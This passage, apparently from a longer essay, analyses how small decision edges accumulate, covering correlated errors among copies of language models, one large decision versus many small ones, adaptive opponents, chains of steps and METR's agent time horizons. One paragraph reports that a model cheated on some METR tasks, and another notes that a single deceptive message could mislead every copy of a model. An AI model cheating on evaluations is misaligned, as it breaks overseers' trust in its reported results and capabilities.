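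Suppose a bettor's method is right 54% of the time in one regime and 48% in the other, and the two are equally likely. On average she is right 51% of the time. But if the regime never changes, her chance of being ahead after a very long series is only 50%, since she is almost certain to win in the first regime and lose in the second. The correlation between any two of her results is just 0.0036. The bell-curve formula would give her a 63% chance, which is too high because the shared error takes only two values. If the regime were redrawn every 1,000 bets, her edge would accumulate again, with a crossover of about 11,500 bets, compared with 2,500 if her results were independent.

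### Many copies of one AI model

Running copies of an AI system is an easy way to make more decisions. With 100 copies at separate tables, Pluribus could reach its estimated crossover in about 80 minutes instead of nearly six days. The cards at different tables are independent, but every copy has the same flaws in its strategy. Copies of a language model also have the same weights, the numbers set during training that it uses to compute its responses, so they tend to make the same mistakes.

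Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured how much averaging answers from copies of the same model reduces error. They collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open-weight models to 529 Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. For a typical model, 91% of the variance in its errors came from errors shared by all its copies on the same question. By the formula, 30 such copies count as 1.1 independent ones. Averaging the answers of 30 copies reduced the error by only 1.7%, compared with at least 74% if their errors had been independent.

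Letting the copies discuss their answers did not help much. In teams of five, three rounds of answers removed 93% of the disagreement but barely changed the copies' shared error.

Using different models helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions and 71 models on another set of 14,042. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time in the first set and 60% in the second. Random choice among the wrong answers would have given 13% and 33%. Pairs from the same company agreed more often, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

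These agreement rates can't be used directly as correlations in the formula. The comparison with random choice also assumes that all wrong answers are equally tempting, and people might favour the same wrong ones too. But a majority vote still fails when most voters choose the same wrong answer, whatever the reason. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98%.

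Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured correlations between models' errors in judging which of two responses to a prompt was better. Ten judges built from five small open-weight models had an average error correlation of 0.21 and counted as 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at about 92%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three counted as 1.4. Adding weaker judges can raise the effective number of independent judges without improving the result. A mixed group of 11 counted as 3.8, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three more accurate models.

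Shared errors also appear in forecasts. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, put 568 questions about events whose outcomes were already known to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. This figure overstates their shared mistakes, because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Three forecasters who all correctly gave a 70% chance to events that happen 70% of the time would have errors with a correlation of 1.

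### Copies in different situations

All these experiments gave the models the same questions. An operator with 1,000 copies would usually give them different work, and the correlation between their errors on a shared question does not determine how their errors on different questions would be related. Suppose 100 copies of a typical model from the Fermi study all answer the same 50 questions. The 100 answers to each question count as about 1.1 independent decisions, for a total of 55. If the copies instead answered 5,000 different questions between them, and errors on different questions were unrelated, their answers would count as 5,000 independent decisions.

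Errors on different questions are somewhat related. All 15 models in the Fermi study overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, and the three in Spiro's study overestimated the probability of "yes" outcomes by an average of 7 to 14 percentage points. Such a bias remains however many questions the copies answer, but it is easier to find because it recurs across records. When Fortuna and Bertalanič adjusted the models' answers using questions with known solutions, they removed the overall bias but not the errors specific to each question.

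Copies may also diverge more on longer tasks. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) had models attempt the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split the error into a part that stayed the same across attempts and a part that varied. On science questions, programming tasks and others, the varying part made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Averaging over copies removes only the varying part, so it should help more on long tasks than on quick estimates. The Fermi study tested fairly small models with extended reasoning switched off, which may be one reason its copies agreed so closely.

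Neither study measured how errors are related when copies do different long tasks, such as running separate businesses. Researchers would need to compare failures across tasks and count how many share a cause. A thousand copies running businesses would provide close to a thousand independent decisions if each failed for its own reasons, but the businesses could all fail together if the copies believed the same forged document or misunderstood the same law.

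### One large decision

A small advantage has almost no influence on who wins a single decision, because there are no other decisions over which luck can average out. If the 51% bettor and a 50% rival each make one bet on separate events, she finishes ahead 25.5% of the time, behind 24.5% of the time, and tied the other 50%. Her edge is still worth 0.02 stakes on average, so she has a reason to prefer her own judgement.

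One large decision can also swamp many small ones. If a decision-maker has the same edge per unit staked on every decision, the effective number is

(sum of stakes)² / (sum of squared stakes)

A thousand independent bets of one unit each count as 1,000 equal bets. If someone adds a single bet of 1,000 units, the whole series counts as about 4. Someone who decides well every day for twenty years may therefore end up where she does mostly because of one choice, such as which firm to join or whether to go to war.

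The diffusion claim is strongest when decisions are few and the edge on each is small. A skilled surgeon is much more likely than a layman to succeed at a single operation, so her advantage doesn't depend on a long series. But if chaos keeps everyone's edge on large decisions small, as the ceiling claim holds, and such decisions are rare, luck will settle most of them. Mistakes in irreversible choices also can't be corrected later.

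One could reply that a capable agent can avoid large gambles by breaking them into many small, reversible steps. A commenter on the forum version of Heninger and Johnson's essay makes the related point that intelligence lies in steering events, as an expert pinball player does, rather than passively predicting them.

The benefit can be large. Suppose the 51% bettor has 100 units and wants to double them. If she stakes everything on one bet, she succeeds 51% of the time. If she stakes 10 units at a time until she has either 200 units or none, she succeeds about 60% of the time. If she stakes one unit at a time, she succeeds about 98% of the time, but needs about 4,800 bets on average.

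A player with a disadvantage does better with one large bet than with many small ones. Someone who is right 49% of the time has a 49% chance of doubling her money if she bets it all at once, but only about a 2% chance if she bets one unit at a time. The weaker side in a contest therefore has a reason to force a single decisive battle, and the stronger side may not be able to choose how many decisions there are.

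When all the steps of a decision share an error, splitting the decision does not average the error out, but the shared error makes the early steps more informative about the later ones. Suppose launching a new product everywhere at once is equally likely to gain or lose a firm 100, so the expected profit is zero. If the firm first tries one region with a twentieth of the customers, and the result there reliably shows what will happen elsewhere, it can stop after losing 5 if the product fails and still gain 100 if it succeeds. This raises the expected profit to 47.5.

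The reply therefore works well for decisions that someone can test on a small scale and easily reverse. It is weaker when only the whole action has any effect, when results arrive too late to change course, or when a cautious first step warns a rival. A surprise attack has all three problems. More steps can also add ways to fail if every step has to succeed.

### Opponents who adapt

Averaging over many decisions also works only if the edge lasts. AI Impacts describes markets as "anti-inductive", and the term also fits conflicts, because the other side looks for a way to counter any advantage it notices.

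Suppose the 51% bettor's edge starts at 0.02 stakes and shrinks by 0.1% with every bet. Her expected lead can never exceed 20 stakes, but the noise keeps growing with the square root of the number of bets. Her chance of being ahead peaks at about 66% after about 1,250 bets. If she continues, it falls to 58% after 10,000 bets and 51% after a million. The diffusion claim is right about an edge like this one, though she could keep her expected lead by stopping.

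If her edge on the nth bet is proportional to 1/√n, her lead grows at the same rate as the noise, and her chance of being ahead levels off. Her lead eventually outgrows the noise if the edge shrinks more slowly than this, but not if it shrinks faster.

A decision-maker can also replace an edge when it fades. If the bettor finds a new one every 1,000 bets, her average edge is about 0.013 and she reaches her crossover at about 6,300 bets. Her advantage then depends on continuing to find new edges before rivals copy the old ones. Greater intelligence might help more with finding edges than with any single bet, but rivals can get better at finding them too.

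An opponent can sometimes remove an edge without knowing what it is. For example, the traveller choosing among three bridges could pick at random. If the pursuer kills anyone who crosses the bridge he is guarding, her best strategy is to take the safe bridge about 30% of the time, the one with falling rocks 33% and the one with cobras 37%. She then survives about 60% of the time whichever bridge he guards, so a pursuer with unlimited intelligence would do no better than a dull one, even though nothing in the example is chaotic.

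This defence requires her to know the right probabilities and to choose unpredictably. The calculation is short for three bridges, but in complicated contests people cannot work out the best mixture exactly, and a stronger player can profit from their mistakes. Professional poker players know they should vary their play unpredictably, but Pluribus still appeared to beat them.

Opponents who adapt are a particular danger to an operator who runs many copies of one model. If they find a message that deceives one copy, they can send it to all the others, so errors that were unrelated in ordinary use can happen together. The operator can limit the damage by using different models for different tasks, but different models share errors, which suggests that some messages would deceive several of them.

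## Chains of steps that must all succeed

In the contests described so far, a player who lost a stake or part of her wealth could usually win it back later. Some plans allow no such recovery. A rocket reaches orbit only if its engines, valves and guidance all work, and a proof with one false step proves nothing. If each of n steps succeeds with probability p, and the steps fail independently, the whole plan succeeds with probability

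p^n

The length of plan that succeeds half the time is ln(½)/ln(p).

| Success rate per step | Plan of 100 steps succeeds | Plan of 1,000 steps succeeds | Length that succeeds half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 99.5% | 61% | 0.7% | 138 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |

In a chain of steps that must all succeed, a small edge is most valuable when the planner is already very reliable. Raising her success rate at each step from 99% to 99.5% halves her failure rate, so her plan can be about twice as long with the same chance of success. The same half-point gain matters very little to a planner who is right half the time, because she will probably fail at the first or second step anyway.

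A longer chain makes the better planner's advantage easier to see only up to a certain length. The gap in success rates between the 99% and 99.5% planners is widest at about 138 steps, where they succeed 25% and 50% of the time. At 1,000 steps the better planner is about 150 times as likely to succeed, but she still fails more than 99% of the time.

### Failures that no skill can prevent

Suppose 0.5% of steps fail for reasons nobody could foresee. A planner who also makes a mistake in 1% of steps can complete 46 steps half the time. If she cuts her mistakes to 0.1%, she can complete 115 half the time. A planner who never makes a mistake can still complete only 138 half the time.

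This supports the ceiling claim for plans that nobody can repair. Unforeseeable failures limit p, and therefore the length of the plan, however intelligent the planner is. The limit can still be well above what present planners achieve, as it is for the planner who manages 46 steps.

### Checking and retrying

Now suppose a planner who succeeds on 99% of first attempts always notices a failed step and can retry it once. The step fails only if both attempts fail, which happens 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01%, of the time. Her success rate per step rises to 99.99%, and the length of chain she can complete half the time rises from 69 steps to about 6,900. Retrying also helps with bad luck that no skill could have prevented, as long as the luck is different the second time.

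Repairing single steps takes far less work than starting again. If the planner had to return to the beginning after every failure, she would need about 2.3 million step attempts on average to finish a 1,000-step plan. If she can repeat just the failed step as often as necessary, she needs about 1,010.

The benefit of retrying depends on noticing failures. If she notices only 90% of them, one retry gives her a half-success length of about 640 steps, and unlimited retries raise it only to about 690. Even if she notices every failure, the length is about 137 steps if half of all failures have a cause that also makes the retry fail. Some failures, such as a rocket crash, make a retry impossible.

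### Language models adding numbers

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use the same formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that small gains in accuracy per step can greatly increase the length of tasks that language models complete. The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant and that models never correct a mistake, so the researchers also tested what happens in practice.

Each model received a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model was given a word and had to add its number to a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. A model that was always 99% accurate on each turn would complete 69 turns without a mistake half the time. Qwen3-32B, the best model in this test, fell below 50% within 15 turns.

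The models became less accurate as they went on, partly because of their own earlier mistakes. Sinha and colleagues showed this by replacing the record of a model's past answers with one in which they set the share of errors. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Very large models were almost perfect at that turn when the record was correct, but they too were less accurate when it contained errors. This may be because training teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of errors is likely to contain more.

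In a long task, an early error makes later errors more likely in some systems but not all. Qwen3 models that reasoned at length before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Removing the earlier answers from the record helped the other models, but asking them to check their work did not fully solve the problem.

In another test, Sinha and colleagues measured the longest sum each model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If every step carried the same risk of error, GPT-5's accuracy per step would be about 99.99% and Claude's about 99.95%, so a gap of 0.04 percentage points would account for a fivefold difference in length. However, this test is not a strict chain, because a model can add the numbers in separate groups.

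### METR's time horizons

Most real tasks do not divide into countable steps, so METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. It gives the tasks to AI agents, which are language models with tools, and fits a curve to their success rates. The *50% time horizon* is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this is a measure of difficulty, and that when agents complete a task, they are usually several times faster than people. A thousand unrelated one-hour problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, since they could be split among many workers.

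METR (2026) published these estimates in January:

| Model | 50% time horizon (minutes) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 | 1.6 to 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 | 32 to 106 |
| o3 | 121 | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | 214 | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 | 170 to 729 |

The horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every three months since 2024. If agents failed at a constant rate, the horizon's rise from 3.5 to 320 minutes would mean that their chance of getting through work that takes a human one minute had risen from about 82% to 99.8%.

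Later estimates are less certain. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a mistake in its method had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and estimated Claude Opus 4.6's at about 12 hours. In May it added Claude Mythos Preview, warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks are that long. Of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, METR had timed people on 5 and estimated how long the others would take.

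In June, METR (2026) gave three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon because the model had cheated on some tasks. Counting the attempts in which it cheated as failures gave 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours. Discarding those attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR does not consider any of these figures robust.

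### Whether agents fail at a constant rate

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute of human work. Its success rate then halves with every additional period equal to its 50% horizon T, like the amount of a radioactive substance, so it completes a task of length t with probability

(½)^(t/T)

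This is p^n with minutes in place of steps. The 80% horizon should then be 0.32 times the 50% horizon, since ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.32. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the measured 80% and 50% horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. He found that his curve fitted the success rates of several models about as well as METR's did, but he did not run a formal statistical test.

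Across more models, the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is too wide for a single constant failure rate to explain. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced METR's method, reports 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, while Ord's formula predicts about three times shorter. For Claude Opus 4.6, the formula predicts an 80% horizon of nearly four hours, but METR's curve gives about 1 hour 10 minutes, a tenth of the model's 50% horizon.

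Part of that gap comes from METR's method. Agents occasionally fail very short tasks, which flattens the fitted curve and pushes the 50% and 80% horizons apart. When METR counted Opus 4.6 as passing every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell to 9 hours and its 80% horizon rose to more than 2 hours. A separate correction for errors in the human times gave 7 hours 38 minutes and 1 hour 16 minutes, a ratio of about six to one, which is still a wider gap than the formula predicts.

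Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data, in which the success rate is

e^(−(t/λ)^k)

Here λ sets the time scale and k determines how the failure rate changes during the task. The rate is constant if k is 1, falls if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. If the 80% horizon is four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, k is between about 0.63 and 0.82, which is within his range for leading models.

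This persuaded Ord to withdraw his hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). The difference matters for long tasks. At ten times its 50% horizon, an agent with a constant failure rate would succeed 0.1% of the time, while one with a k of 0.6 would succeed about 6%.

But a curve that covers many tasks can show a falling failure rate even if the rate never changes within any of them. Suppose an agent's success rate halves with every 240 minutes of task length on easy tasks and every 15 minutes on hard ones, and half the tasks are of each kind. Its overall success rate is 80% at 10 minutes and 50% at 45 minutes, so the 80% length is 0.22 times the 50% length. At greater lengths most of its successes come from the easy tasks, so the failure rate appears to fall. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

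METR's results show that tasks of similar length differ greatly in difficulty for an agent. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. With an even chance of success on each attempt, it would have had the same result six times in a row on only about 3% of tasks.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that curves like METR's cannot show that the failure rate falls within a task. When the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, the curve is compatible with a falling, constant or rising rate. Repeated attempts at the same task provide more information. If each task has its own constant rate, and the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, an agent should succeed on both of two attempts at a one-hour task as often as it succeeds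 on a single attempt at a two-hour task.

Leading models succeeded on both attempts more often than that, which suggests a failure rate that rises during a task. In METR's older data, the difference was statistically significant for all five leading models when Zhao compared attempts made at different times. In the newer data, it was significant for three of the five leading models that allowed this comparison. But it was not significant for any of the ten leading models when Zhao used all pairs of attempts on only the newer tasks that METR had timed with people. The result could also mean that difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a person needs. To find out, researchers would have to test agents on shorter and longer versions of the same task.

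A single constant failure rate for all tasks therefore does not fit the evidence, but it is still unclear whether the rate changes within a task. The differences between tasks matter more for how much retrying helps. If GPT-5 had an independent 50% chance on every attempt at a two-hour task, it would succeed at least once in five attempts 97% of the time. But it failed every attempt at about a third of such tasks, so with more attempts it would probably still solve close to two-thirds of them, even if someone could always recognise a success.

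The evidence is weakest at the high success rates that long chains require. METR's curve and Hamilton's fit the data about equally well, but Ord notes that Hamilton's gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long as METR's. METR has too few tasks to measure horizons at such high rates.

### Plans outside software

METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, and a computer can score the results. An agent can often run its program, see an error and try again, which is a form of feedback control. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that agents still struggled when they had no clear feedback or had to seek out information themselves. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) also acknowledges that AI capabilities vary greatly by type of task.

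The rapid growth of time horizons shows that agents have been making fewer avoidable mistakes. We can learn little from it about how common unavoidable failures are, because well-specified software tasks have few of them. A plan to win an election or enter a new market, however, may depend on other people's choices and on events that no test can reproduce.

Suppose a plan has 100 steps. The planner can check and retry 97 of them, which raises the success rate of each to 99.99%. The other three are irreversible, and each has a 20% chance of failing for reasons nobody can foresee. The plan succeeds about 50.7% of the time, and eliminating every failure in the 97 steps would raise that only to 51.2%. The planner would gain far more by finding a plan with only two irreversible steps, which would succeed about 63% of the time.
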